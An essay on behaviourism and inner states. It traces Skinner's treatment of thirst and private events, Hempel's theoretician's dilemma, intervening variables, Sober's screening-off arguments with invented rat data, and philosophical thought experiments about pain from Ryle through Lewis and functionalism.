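Skinner kept Watson's two goals, to predict behaviour and to control it. In a 1950 paper that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he had warned that theories about what happens between cause and behaviour often discourage psychologists from looking for variables they can manipulate. In 1953 he argued that thirst is useless for controlling behaviour unless someone can change it directly, and that nobody could. Experimenters made animals thirsty by changing the external cause, the first link in the chain, when they withheld water or fed the animals salt. He doubted that anyone would ever be able to produce a particular act by altering the nervous system directly.

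Neuroscientists can now make chosen neurons in mice sensitive to light and switch them on through an optical fibre. In an experiment from *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), mice licked for water about 508 times on average while light stimulated their thirst neurons, and control mice licked about 3 times. Such stimulation works even in animals that have drunk their fill. An hour of stimulation that ended before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking. Drinking therefore depended on the present state of these neurons, and their history could be ignored, which is the advantage Skinner had said a direct measure of thirst would have. By contrast, stimulating hunger neurons in advance made mice eat more afterwards. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (2025) describes neurons in another part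 of the brain that also make mice drink when they do not need water.

*TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons* (2024) reports that silencing one group of thirst neurons stopped dehydrated mice from drinking water, but not from taking in salt. The mice were still dehydrated, so the change in drinking must have come from the change in the neurons. The law that connects deprivation with drinking therefore holds only while the neural link between them is intact. These experiments concern a state of the brain and leave open what the mice feel.

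Skinner had anticipated such a discovery. He wrote that even if someone found a way to change inner states directly, people would still control most human behaviour through the environment, and psychologists would still have to study how. This is fair, since teachers and therapists do not change inner states directly. But his argument then supports studying the environment as well as inner states, and no longer justifies leaving inner states out.

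The argument also had a gap even before anyone had manipulated a thirst neuron, because knowing an animal's inner state can help an experimenter control its behaviour through the environment. Suppose an experimenter wants all 100 of the deprived rats in the table to drink. A blood test for thirst would identify the ten that are not thirsty, and the experimenter could then salt their food. Skinner accepted this kind of reasoning about heredity, and he could have applied it to thirst. He wrote in the same chapter that nobody can change a person's genes after conception, but that knowing about them "may enable us to make better use of other causes".

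Hayes and Brownstein gave the fullest defence of control as a goal. They argued that control, besides having practical uses, is a test of whether an explanation is right. An event that regularly comes before some behaviour may do so by coincidence or be only part of the real cause, and psychologists find out by changing the event and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The goal of control also gives them a point at which to stop, since otherwise they could trace the background of any act back without end. One objection was that astronomers explain the planets without controlling them. Hayes and Brownstein replied that astronomy relies on principles that physicists have tested by experiment.

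Hayes and Brownstein used poker players to illustrate the danger of ending an explanation too early. If good Monopoly players also tend to be good at poker, nobody thinks that one skill explains the other. But when people hear that good poker players feel self-confident, they think they have learned part of the reason for the players' success. Hayes and Brownstein considered the two cases alike. In each, one thing a person does goes with another, and a psychologist still has to find out what produced both and what connects them. They thought the same was true of thinking. If a thought regularly comes before an action, a psychologist has to explain where the thought came from and how it came to influence the action.

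This is sound advice, but following it means explaining thoughts as well as actions rather than leaving thoughts out. Hayes and Brownstein also accepted that goals are a matter of choice. By their account, a psychologist who wants to know how the parts of a system work together, and who tests theories by prediction alone, is not making a mistake. The case against inner causes then applies only to people who share Skinner's goals.

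Even for those people, the argument depends on what counts as environment. Hayes and Brownstein argued that scientists can act on an organism only from outside its behaviour, so a rule for controlling behaviour has to start there. They added that an event counts as "environmental" if it can in principle be used directly for both prediction and control, and that some such events are inside the skin. By this definition, the firing of a thirst neuron could count as part of the environment once a scientist can switch it on with light. One could still claim that all causes of behaviour are environmental, but the claim would no longer exclude the inner states that Skinner wanted to leave out. Overskeid objects to the concept of environment partly because researchers who believe that only the environment can start behaviour may overlook a more effective way to change it, such as changing how a person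 interprets a situation.

### Private events as behaviour, 1963 to 1969

Skinner returned to inner causes in "Behaviorism at Fifty", a 1963 essay that he reprinted with long notes in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*. He wrote that a science of behaviour must consider events inside the skin, "not as physiological mediators of behavior, but as part of behavior itself". On this view, silent speech, for example, is something a person does, and psychologists have to explain it just as they have to explain talking and walking.

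Skinner called the states that other psychologists put between environment and behaviour "mental way stations". To show how readily people invent them, he described a classroom demonstration in which he used food to train a hungry pigeon to turn clockwise. Students who wrote down what they had seen said that the pigeon expected food, hoped for it or felt that turning would bring it. They had seen only that the pigeon got food when it turned and came to turn more often. Skinner suggested that they were describing what they themselves would have felt. The demonstration shows that the students went beyond the evidence, but not that the pigeon expected nothing.

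Skinner thought way stations were especially tempting when a long time separates cause and effect, as when a childhood punishment affects an adult. But something has to carry the effect across those years. Skinner acknowledged this in a later work that Overskeid quotes, describing one gap between what the environment does and how the organism responds, and another between consequences and the change they make in behaviour. "Only brain science can fill those gaps," he wrote. *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* describes the same problem in research on schedules of reinforcement, the rules that determine when an animal's responses earn a reward. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster tried to explain the effects of schedules without supposing that the animal processes information. According to the article, later followers of Skinner have typically concluded that some such process must bridge the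 time between the cause and the behaviour.

Skinner also conceded in the essay that events at a way station might alter the relation between environment and behaviour. For example, a painful memory may have no effect if the person represses it, and someone with conflicting reasons may reconcile them by making a decision. He believed that psychologists could study these cases as interactions among environmental variables, but admitted that they had not fully done so and that the cases remained "a formidable stronghold" for his opponents.

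In the notes, Skinner went further and denied that feelings cause behaviour. A person who has gone without food eats and also feels hungry, but the feelings are "at best accompaniments of the behavior, not causes". He said the same of ideas. The philosopher Brand Blanshard had objected that on the behaviourist view Newton's ideas about gravitation never affected what Newton wrote. Skinner accepted this and replied that the ideas Newton did not express were not the causes of those he did express, and that both came from the same history.

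In Skinner's 1953 account, lack of water produces thirst and thirst produces drinking. In his 1969 notes, the environment (E) produces the feeling (I) and the behaviour (B) separately, so that I = f(E) and B = h(E), and the feeling has no effect on the behaviour. Changing only the inner state would therefore change the behaviour in the 1953 account but not in the 1969 one.

Dehydrated mice stopped drinking when experimenters silenced their thirst neurons, as a causal chain running through thirst would predict. Skinner could have accepted that result, because he distinguished the bodily condition a person feels from the act of feeling it. He allowed that the condition is relevant to the causes of behaviour and denied only that the feeling must be. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the feeling of thirst without disturbing the bodily condition, and silencing the neurons may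 well remove both. The distinction helps Skinner less with the example of Newton, because working out an idea silently is itself something a person does, and Skinner had said in 1953 that picturing the pieces of a cube can help someone count them.

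## When an inner variable changes the predictions, from 1958

Skinner's argument about thirst would apply equally well to electrons. Physicists use observations to work out what invisible things are doing, and then predict more observations, so someone could ask why they do not go straight from observations to predictions. Hempel asked this general question in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). He quoted Skinner's three-link argument beside a remark by Hull, who wondered why anyone with secure equations leading from conditions to behaviour should "use several equations where one would do".

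According to the dilemma, a theory's terms are certainly unnecessary if they fail to connect observations with one another, and they are also unnecessary if they succeed, because a law that connects the observations directly could replace them. Hempel remarked that this conclusion suits extreme methodological behaviourists.

The argument works for some terms. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, because some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so anyone can rewrite the rule in terms of weight and volume without losing anything.

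Most theoretical terms have no such definition, but the logician William Craig had proved that scientists could in principle remove those too. His method lists everything a theory implies about observable things and uses that list as the new theory. The new theory supports the same deductions from one observation to another. But the list is infinite, and generating it requires the old theory. Hempel thought it would be unmanageable in practice and would not lead scientists to new ideas.

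Skinner could have called this a mere inconvenience. Hempel's other objection was that scientists also use theories to make probable inferences, which Craig's list can lose. Suppose a theory says that white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, and ignites at 30°C. The theory doesn't let anyone deduce one of these observations from another, since something could have the first five properties without being phosphorus. Craig's list for this theory therefore contains only logical truths. Yet a chemist who finds the first five properties in a lump can reasonably conclude that it is phosphorus and will ignite at 30°C.

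The chemist can make the prediction before anyone has heated such a lump. A behaviourist might add the rule that things with these five properties usually catch fire, but that rule would need evidence of its own.

Hempel's argument needs some care, because evidence for a hypothesis does not always support what the hypothesis implies. Learning that a playing card is black makes it more likely to be the ace of spades, but no more likely to be an ace. The phosphorus inference is safe if the five properties make phosphorus very probable, since fire is then at least as probable. But the theory alone does not specify how probable they make phosphorus. Lutz recounts in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel came to regard the general picture of theories behind the essay as "misleading", though "not strictly untenable".

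### Summaries and hidden things

Whether a psychologist can do without an inner variable depends partly on what kind of variable it is. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, compared the electrical resistance of a wire with an electron. Stating a wire's resistance means stating how much current flows through it at a given voltage. An electron is supposed to be a thing, and claims about electrons go beyond the observations that support them. MacCorquodale and Meehl wanted psychologists to keep "intervening variable" for concepts like resistance and to call concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs". Many psychologists went on using "intervening variable" for both, so "pure intervening variable" is a clearer name for a concept like resistance.

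MacCorquodale and Meehl asked whether a concept could be wrong even if all the laws about behaviour were right. Hull calculated an animal's habit strength from the number of rewards it had received, their size, their delay, and the timing of the signal and the response. If "habit strength" is only a name for the result of that calculation, anyone who accepts the equation has accepted habit strength. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that the same equation could be divided into 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, and that convenience is the only reason to prefer one. But if habit strength is also a change in the nervous system, the equation might fit every rat perfectly even if that change did not exist.

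They classed Skinner's "drive" as a pure intervening variable. They wrote that because he assumed nothing about inner events, no discovery about them could undermine his account. For the same reason, his drive could not explain why the laws of behaviour hold, just as resistance does not explain why a wire resists current.

Even a pure intervening variable can lead to a risky prediction when psychologists measure it in more than one way. Electric current, for example, can be measured by how much silver it deposits from a solution or by how far it deflects a needle, and no definition guarantees that the two measurements will agree. Similarly, Hull held that one inner quantity determines how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond, and how long it goes on responding once the rewards stop. MacCorquodale and Meehl observed that these three measures must then be perfectly correlated,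 apart from measurement error, although the relationship between them might be curved. They did not yet know whether the facts would support Hull.

### Three causes and three measures of thirst

In 1959, the American experimental psychologist Neal Miller applied this reasoning to thirst in "Liberalization of basic S-R concepts", a chapter that *Motivational effects of drugs* cites. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution, and can then measure how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine must be in the water before it refuses to drink. Connecting each cause directly to each measure takes nine relations. Putting thirst in the middle reduces this to six, with three from the causes to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

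The saving grows with the number of causes and measures, and disappears when there are only two of each. But the shorter list is useful only if it is true. The six-relation account implies that if six hours without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink the same amount, they also make rats press the bar equally fast and tolerate equally bitter water. The nine-relation account is compatible with this result and with any other.

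Sometimes the measures agree. *Osmotic thirst and vasopressin release in humans* describes a double-blind experiment in which seven healthy young men received infusions of strong or weak salt solution. Only the strong solution raised the sodium in their blood, their thirst ratings and their level of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys save water. This is weak evidence that thirst is a single state, because with only two conditions to compare, measures of two separate states could easily rise together.

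*Tolerance for quinine under cholinergic versus deprivation induced thirst* (1973) reports a harder test. Some animals drank because they had gone without water, and others because the experimenters had stimulated cells that respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The experimenters matched the two groups for how much water they drank in separate tests. On the six-relation account, the groups should also have tolerated the same amount of quinine. But animals given quinine 10 minutes after stimulation accepted significantly lower concentrations than the deprived animals. After 25 minutes the difference was no longer significant. A single variable could still explain these results if the thirst was still building up at 10 minutes, but a non-significant difference does not show that the groups had become equal.

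Hunger is a harder case, because what an animal needs, what it will work for and how much it eats are evidently not measures of a single quantity. Miller and two colleagues had titled a report on rats "Decreased 'hunger' but increased food intake", and in another paper Miller recommended using a variety of measures. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes hungry rats that walked slowly to a place where milk went straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could taste it. Dogs that received their daily calories through a vein kept eating.

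Some disagreements may arise because a measure responds to things other than the drive. According to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, a pleasant or unpleasant taste can override the body's control of its fluids in humans, and small animals drink with their meals and before they become thirsty. The amount an animal drinks is therefore an imperfect measure of thirst. Psychologists can respond by correcting the measure, supposing several inner states, or going back to the nine relations. But if they explain away every disagreement, the claim that there is one thirst no longer predicts anything.

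Researchers can now record from thirst neurons instead of inferring thirst from outside. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, let animals drink without being hydrated by the water. The thirst neurons still quietened rapidly, in proportion to how much the animals drank, and stayed quiet for tens of minutes. Licking or swallowing alone did not have this effect, so water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded after repeated drinking without hydration, which shows that the animals had learned it. Their thirst fell along with the activity of the neurons, whereas a psychologist who equated thirst with lack of water in the body would expect them to go on drinking as before. So dehydration and the passage of water through the mouth both act on the same inner state. Skinner could fairly have added that the animal's history explains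 why the mouth has this influence.

### One cause, then two

In 1953, Skinner claimed that information about the inner link may help explain how behaviour depends on the environment but cannot alter that dependence. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined this claim in "Methodological Behaviorism, Causal Chains, and Causal Forks" (2017). The title uses "methodological behaviorism" in an unusual sense, to mean Skinner's claim that explanations can leave inner states out.

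The idea of screening off makes it easier to see what is at stake. A screens off B from C when, once A is known, B gives no further information about C:

P(C | A and B) = P(C | A and not B).

Among the 200 invented rats with and without water, thirst screened off the rats' history from their drinking, because thirsty rats were equally likely to drink whatever their history. History did not screen off thirst from drinking, because deprived rats were much more likely to drink if they were thirsty. If Skinner's 1969 account of feelings is right, the environment causes both the feeling and the behaviour. It then screens off the feeling from the behaviour, because a common cause screens off each effect from the other, as Sober explains in discussing the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle. Someone who ignores the common cause may mistake one effect for the cause of the other.

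For a single chain, Skinner was right about the relation between environment and behaviour. In the invented example, 73% of the deprived rats drank and 17% of the others did. Thirst accounts for the 56-point gap, because deprivation raises the probability of thirst by 0.8, thirst raises the probability of drinking by 0.7, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But deprivation could have produced the same two percentages directly, so a psychologist who has only those percentages cannot tell whether anything comes between deprivation and drinking.

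Sober then considered two environmental states that both contribute to one behaviour. He argued that if both act through a single inner state, positing that state does affect what one should predict about environment and behaviour. Suppose a day without water makes every rat thirsty, salty food does too, and 80% of thirsty rats drink, while no other rats do. If both causes work only through thirst, and thirst does not come in degrees, 80% of rats exposed to both will drink. If the causes instead work by independent routes, each of which fails 20% of the time, both will fail only 4% of the time, and 96% of the rats will drink. A psychologist who has tested each cause alone therefore needs to know about the inner state to predict their combined effect.

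This prediction depends on assuming that each cause always produces thirst. Without some such assumption, one yes-or-no state can fit any rates of drinking in the four groups of rats (those with neither cause, only the first, only the second, or both), because a theorist can choose a suitable probability of thirst for each group.

In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober had already proposed a way to test models with intervening variables against models without them. He applied it to a conditioning experiment and to whether chimpanzees understand that others have minds. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) describes how Sober returned to chimpanzees in a later book, looking for what connects the things a chimpanzee can see with its social behaviour. A chimpanzee that avoids food when a rival is watching might be thinking about what the rival sees, or might just be responding to the direction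 of the rival's head. Testing one cue and one response cannot settle which explanation is right, for the same reason that testing one cause of thirst and one kind of drinking cannot settle whether thirst is an intervening variable.

### An invented example with two behaviours

Suppose rats live in four environments, and an experimenter records how often they drink from a dish and how often they press a lever for water. The experimenter cannot see how likely the rats are to be thirsty.

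| Environment | Probability of thirst (hidden) | Rate of drinking | Rate of lever pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, plain food | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Water, salty food | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| No water, plain food | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| No water, salty food | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The example makes two assumptions. A rat is either thirsty or not, with no degrees in between, and thirst screens off the environment from each behaviour. Thirsty rats therefore drink with probability 0.9 and press with probability 0.6 in all four environments, while other rats drink with probability 0.1 and press with probability 0.2. If q is the probability of thirst in an environment,

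P(drink) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

P(press) = 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q.

Eliminating q gives a relation between two things that the experimenter can observe:

P(press) = 0.15 + 0.5 × P(drink).

If a yes-or-no inner state screens off the environment, the four environments must lie on a straight line on a graph of pressing against drinking. Any two of them fix the line, so the other two can be used to test it. Someone who had measured both behaviours in the top and bottom rows, but only drinking in the second row, could predict that rats in the second row would press 36% of the time. If they pressed 50% of the time, no such state could account for the results. A model that connects each environment directly with each behaviour does not require the points to lie on a line. It needs eight rates, whereas the line needs six numbers: its slope, its height and the four rates of drinking.

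Real rates would include sampling error, so the experimenter would need to test statistically whether the points depart from a line by more than chance. Even a clear departure would leave other inner states possible. For example, if mildly thirsty rats drink readily but will not work for water, the points could bend away from the line even though thirst causes all the behaviour.

Recording both behaviours in the same rats allows another test. Suppose that thirst is the only thing that links drinking with pressing in a given rat. In the second environment, 40% of the rats are thirsty, so the proportion that both drink and press is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 22.8%. About 54% of the rats that drink also press, compared with 23% of those that do not drink. All these rats have had water and salty food, yet whether a rat drinks still helps predict whether it will press, so the rats must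 differ in some further way. That difference might be an inner state or something unrecorded in their histories.

### The behaviourist reply

A behaviourist can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it supports mental states. The letter q could stand for a pure intervening variable, and "thirst" could name the fact that certain conditions raise the rates of drinking and pressing together. Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It — Part 2*, treats much mental vocabulary this way. He holds that talk of a disposition describes how probable some behaviour has become through the organism's dealings with its environment. He sees the disposition as an effect of those dealings rather than a cause of the behaviour.

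Moore also thinks psychologists rarely treat an inner variable as only a summary. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It — Part 1* (Moore, 2013) quotes the psychologist Gregory Kimble on the practice of defining inner variables by what experimenters do and observe: "the whole point of it is to admit unobservables." Tolman's career supports Moore. Tolman had introduced intervening variables to break a complicated function into manageable parts, but in 1949 he gave up the pure kind because he had decided they were no real help unless they belonged to a model from which he could deduce new relationships to look for. Skinner had called such quantities "third variables" rather than "intervening variables", and he later suggested that this difference in names may have marked the point where his science split from what became cognitive psychology.

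Behaviour analysts still take Skinner's side of that division. *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (2025), a blog post from their international association, ABAI, follows Skinner's 1960s view that private events are behaviour to explain, not causes of other behaviour.

Hempel argued that to assert that a theory's drives and habit strengths exist is to assert that the theory is true, which scientists can test in the ordinary way. A straight line would pass such a test, and so would support the existence of a state with the causes and effects that the theory gives it. The reply is right that this result would not show that thirst is mental or that a rat feels anything, because it would leave open what else is true of that state.

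But if thirst is only a name for the joint rise in drinking and pressing, it cannot also explain why they rise together. Moore allows that physiology takes part in all behaviour, though as what he calls a material cause rather than an initiating one. If the thirst neurons link the two behaviours, an explanation of the pattern has to mention an inner state, even if it uses no mental words.

Some questions about behaviour can be answered without such an explanation. In *Methodological behaviorism, evolution, and game theory*, Sober (1985) concluded that the only substantial objection to the behaviourist method still allows the method to be appropriate in some research programmes, and he gave examples from evolutionary biology. To explain why natural selection favoured animals that drink at dusk, a biologist can compare the water they gain with the risk from predators, without knowing what inner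 state sends them to the river.

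## Imagined cases that separate inner states from behaviour, 1949 to 1994

While psychologists argued about whether a science of behaviour needs inner states, philosophers asked whether a mind could exist without showing in behaviour, and whether something without a mind could behave convincingly as if it had one. Because they were asking what is possible rather than what happens, they argued mostly from invented cases. Many were replies to philosophers who had tied the mind closely to behaviour, especially Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein.

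### A brittle glass and a beetle in a box

Ryle, who taught at Oxford, argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people misread words such as "vain", "clever" and "believes" when they take them to name hidden events that cause behaviour. When a glass breaks, one person might explain that a stone hit it, which names an earlier event. Another might explain that the glass was brittle, which describes what sort of thing it is. Ryle thought that explaining a boast by vanity is like explaining the break by brittleness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another comparison, in which a bird that migrates by flying south is doing only one thing, and its migrating does not cause it to fly south.

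Like the logical behaviourists, Ryle thought that many mental words describe dispositions. But he did not think anyone could write out the full list of test conditions that Hempel had imagined for toothache, because people can express a belief through an open-ended range of actions.

This is a claim about what mental words mean, and it leaves open what goes on inside a vain person. A glass is brittle because of how its molecules bond, and chemists can study those bonds, but people can use the word "brittle" without knowing any chemistry. The account also suits vanity better than toothache. A toothache can begin at three o'clock and wake someone at four, so it seems much more like an event than a disposition. Ryle himself was dissatisfied with his chapter on sensation.

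Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after his death, uses imagined cases to discuss sensations. In one, everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking in their own. The boxes might hold different things, things that keep changing, or nothing at all. Wittgenstein argued that if people could still use the word, it would not be the name of the thing in the box. He also imagined someone whose memory is so bad that he keeps calling different sensations "pain", yet who uses the word just as everyone else does. He compared this case to a wheel that turns without moving anything else, which he said is not part of the mechanism.

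Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that the word "pain" gets its meaning by labelling a private object in each person. He suggested that children learn to say "it hurts" in place of crying. He insisted that he did not want to deny mental processes, and his argument gives no reason to, since the box in his example could contain a beetle even if the word "beetle" did not name it.

The comparison also assumes that the contents of the box can change without changing how anyone uses the word "beetle". Ordinary pain is different, because people whose toothache gets worse usually say so. On Skinner's account, the inflamed tooth helps to prompt what they say. Wittgenstein's argument works against a sensation that could vary freely while everything else stayed the same. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* applies his ideas to medicine and argues that researchers swing between treating pain as wholly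 private and reducing it to a biological marker.

### People who hide every pain

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that logical behaviourists had confused a cause with its effects. Doctors once identified polio by its symptoms. After researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, the doctors would have been contradicting themselves or changing the word's meaning. Putnam thought it more natural to say that the word had always meant whatever disease normally causes the symptoms. People similarly identify pain by the wincing and groaning it normally causes, but Putnam argued that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects."

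Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" to show that pain might lack its usual effects. The adults feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they believe it is wrong to show it. After years of training they never wince, sweat or clench their fists, though they will admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. A behaviourist might say that their children still cry, which is enough to justify talk of pain in the species. So Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing their parents' beliefs about pain.

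Putnam then imagined that one adult gives up the ideology and begins to wince and groan, but reports that the pains are no worse than before. He found it absurd that, on the behaviourist's view, only this one person's existence makes it proper to say that the whole species feels pain.

Putnam's super-spartans still talk about their pains, so he also imagined people who do not. In his "X-world", people have hidden their pain for so long that they pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that the pain is intolerable and that he will scream if it lasts another minute, but then remember that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concluded that nothing about a person's behaviour follows from the statement that they are in pain, not even what they will normally or probably do.

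A behaviourist can try to answer by defining mental states as dispositions to behave. A paralysed man who wants to move would move if he could, and a doctor can describe in physical terms what prevents him. By the same reasoning, the X-worlder in pain would scream if he stopped caring about his family's honour. But caring about honour is a mental state, so this definition of pain is circular, an objection philosophers had raised to such definitions in the 1950s.

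Putnam also answered the objection that nobody could test whether X-worlders feel pain, since they act exactly like people who do not know what it is. He replied that the two groups may still differ inside. He supposed that scientists discover a new kind of wave coming from human brains and learn to decode it into people's unspoken thoughts. The same code then turns the waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent English, including complaints about pain, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Astronomers reason in the same way when they identify cadmium in the sun from lines in its spectrum, though nobody has ever heated cadmium there to check. Putnam accepted that such evidence could mislead. If scientists later decoded a different wave in which the X-worlders gloated about fooling the Earthlings with fake thoughts, the scientists would have to reconsider their conclusion.

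This is a strong reply to Carnap and Hempel's early view to the extent that they relied on outward behaviour, though Hempel's list for toothache also included processes in the nervous system. It is a weaker reply to Skinner, who would have called the X-worlder's silent complaint very small-scale behaviour and the decoder an instrument that makes it public.

### Pain with the wrong causes, and minds that cannot act

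X-worlders would groan if they let themselves, but in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), the American philosopher David Lewis imagined a man whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It helps him concentrate on mathematics, and when it is intense he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers. He has no wish to get rid of it. Yet it feels to him just as pain feels to anyone else.

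Lewis paired the madman with a Martian who hates pain, avoids it and cries out as people do, but has no human nerves. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. Lewis thought both could be in pain, and that a good theory had to allow for both. A theory that defines pain by what it does seems to leave out the madman, and one that defines it as a process in human nerves leaves out the Martian.

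In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground of their planet and passionately interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, and may hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. But they have no means of moving or making a sound, and never had any. Unlike a paralysed person, whose muscles would work if a doctor could repair the damage, a weather watcher has no damage to repair, so saying what it would do if it could act requires imagining a different creature.

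Strawson needed only the claim that such creatures are possible, so he did not have to explain why they would evolve when hoping for sunshine would do them no good. Most people seem to understand the story easily, but that is weaker evidence of possibility than it looks, because a story can make sense on the surface and still hide a contradiction. Putnam accepted this, but he thought that anyone who alleges a contradiction should be able to point to it.

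### The behaviourist answer

Howard Rachlin, who held that mental states are patterns of overt behaviour extended over time, answered Putnam in a 1985 article that later appeared in Portuguese as *Dor e comportamento* (2010). He imagined a super-spartan warrior who takes a lance in the shoulder without a sound and calmly tells a doctor the next day that the pain has been terrible ever since. The doctor finds the wound, which is what needs treatment. Rachlin argued that the doctor can take the warrior's remark as a response to the wound and need not suppose that something called pain comes between them.

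Rachlin added an inventor who gives every X-worlder a red light on the head. The light glows whenever the inner mechanism that Putnam would call pain is active. Ball games stop when a player's light comes on. People with bright lights get sympathy, days off and strong drugs, and clinics soon open for those whose lights shine too much. Rachlin thought the light would then do what crying and groaning do for us. He also thought X-worlders would be under an illusion if they spoke of a light shining inside while the one outside was dark.

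But if the glow were the pain, a doctor could cure the pain by removing the bulb. In our world, stopping one sign of pain does not stop pain behaviour, because a person whose groans went unheard would find some other way to complain. X-worlders show no sign of pain except the glow, so removing the bulb would end all their pain behaviour, even though the mechanism that made it glow would carry on as before.

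Rachlin called his dispute with Putnam partly one about words, and did not claim to have refuted him. A physiologist uses "pain" for the inner mechanism and regards groaning as its expression, whereas Rachlin used "pain" for groaning, limping and other such behaviour, and regarded the mechanism as what makes it possible. He thought that success in treating pain should decide between these usages, and admitted that in 1985 nobody could say which had proved more successful. He also allowed that someone may be in pain while showing no sign of it at that moment, just as a rat may be pressing a lever ten times a minute although its paw is in the air at a given instant.

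Baum took a stricter view. He wrote that someone who succeeds in showing no pain behaviour at all is not in pain, whatever they may say later. In one of his examples, a football player makes a great catch with a broken rib and afterwards says that he was ignoring the pain. Baum replied that the player could only have been ignoring the rib, and that to onlookers he was not in pain during the catch. Baum would tell a person who insists on having hidden a pain from everyone, "You were faking not being in pain, so to speak". But a person can fake not being in pain only if they are in pain. Adding "so to speak" hardly removes the difficulty, because Baum still needs a way to distinguish this person from one who felt fine.

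Suppose two guests at a wedding have each broken a rib, and one has had an injection that numbs it. Both smile throughout. If asked the next day, one will say that it hurt and the other that it did not, so a behaviourist who watches for long enough will find a difference. Now suppose that both die in a crash on the way home. Their behaviour never differed, and on Baum's view neither was in pain. Yet the drug had blocked the nerves of only one guest, which is why they would have given different answers. A behaviourist could count what they would have said, but this returns to dispositions, which Rachlin had wanted to avoid by identifying mental states with past and present behaviour.

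The view still makes some sense as a rule of practice, since a doctor who sees no sign of pain has no reason to treat it. But that rule concerns what an observer can detect, and both guests' relatives would surely want to know which of them had suffered.

### Defining a state by its causal role

A note in Putnam's paper mentions an alternative he was developing elsewhere, which became functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role: what brings it about, how it interacts with other inner states and what it leads to. A handout by Protevi (2016) defines pain, for example, as whatever detects damage, starts avoidance and prompts calls for help. Something other than a human nerve could do this, so a functionalist can accept that Lewis's Martian is in pain.

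Functionalism keeps the behaviourist's idea that a mental state has to do with stimuli and responses, but adds that it also has to do with other mental states. This looks circular. Lewis had shown how to avoid the circle by defining all the states together. Take a very crude theory of pain: injury causes pain, pain causes a wish for it to stop, and the wish causes crying unless the person has resolved to hide it. Now replace each mental term with a letter. A person is in pain if and only if there are inner states X, Y and Z such that

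- injury causes X,
- X causes Y,
- Y causes crying unless the person is in Z, and
- the person is in X.

The definition no longer contains any mental words. It is far too simple, since many things other than pain could fit it, but one could apply the same procedure to a longer theory.

An X-worlder fits the definition. He is permanently in Z, so he never cries, but injury still causes X and X still causes Y. His pain makes him think about screaming, and hiding it takes effort, so it passes Kim's test of reality without causing overt behaviour. The weather watchers' states pass the same test, because their hopes lead to disappointments. But these states do not fit the definition as it stands, since nothing makes the weather watchers cry. A functionalist has to say that filling most of the role is enough, and it is unclear how much can be missing.

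The madman is a harder case, because his state has the wrong causes and effects, even on other inner states. Lewis answered that a state counts as pain if it plays the role of pain in most members of the person's population. The madman is in the state that makes other people groan, so he is in pain, even though it does not make him groan.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described an odd consequence of this in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). Suppose that the state that plays the role of pain in most people plays the role of hunger in the madman and a few others. If everyone else died, the state would play the role of hunger in the remaining population. The madman's pain would then have become hunger, though nothing in him had changed. It is very hard to believe that whether someone is in pain could depend on who else is alive. Anyone who rejects that consequence but still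 believes in mad pain must accept that causal role alone does not settle what a state is.

Lewis held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of which states feel like pain. He therefore did not think his theory left out how pain feels. Someone who thinks a state could play pain's whole causal role without feeling like anything will not accept this.

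### A pain that does nothing

If the feeling is something extra, it seems to have no effects, because the state that plays the causal role already produces the groaning, the wish for relief and everything else. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* accepts this conclusion. On the view it describes, brain processes cause both the felt pain and the behaviour, and people mistake the feeling for the cause because the feeling and the behaviour occur so close together.

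The pains and hopes of X-worlders and weather watchers are not epiphenomenal, because they affect other inner states. An epiphenomenal pain affects nothing, so it cannot make Paul say that his tooth aches. According to the usual objection, it could not even make him believe that he has the ache. If the same brain process had somehow occurred without the ache, Paul would have said and believed exactly the same thing. In the terms used earlier, the brain process screens off the ache from the report.

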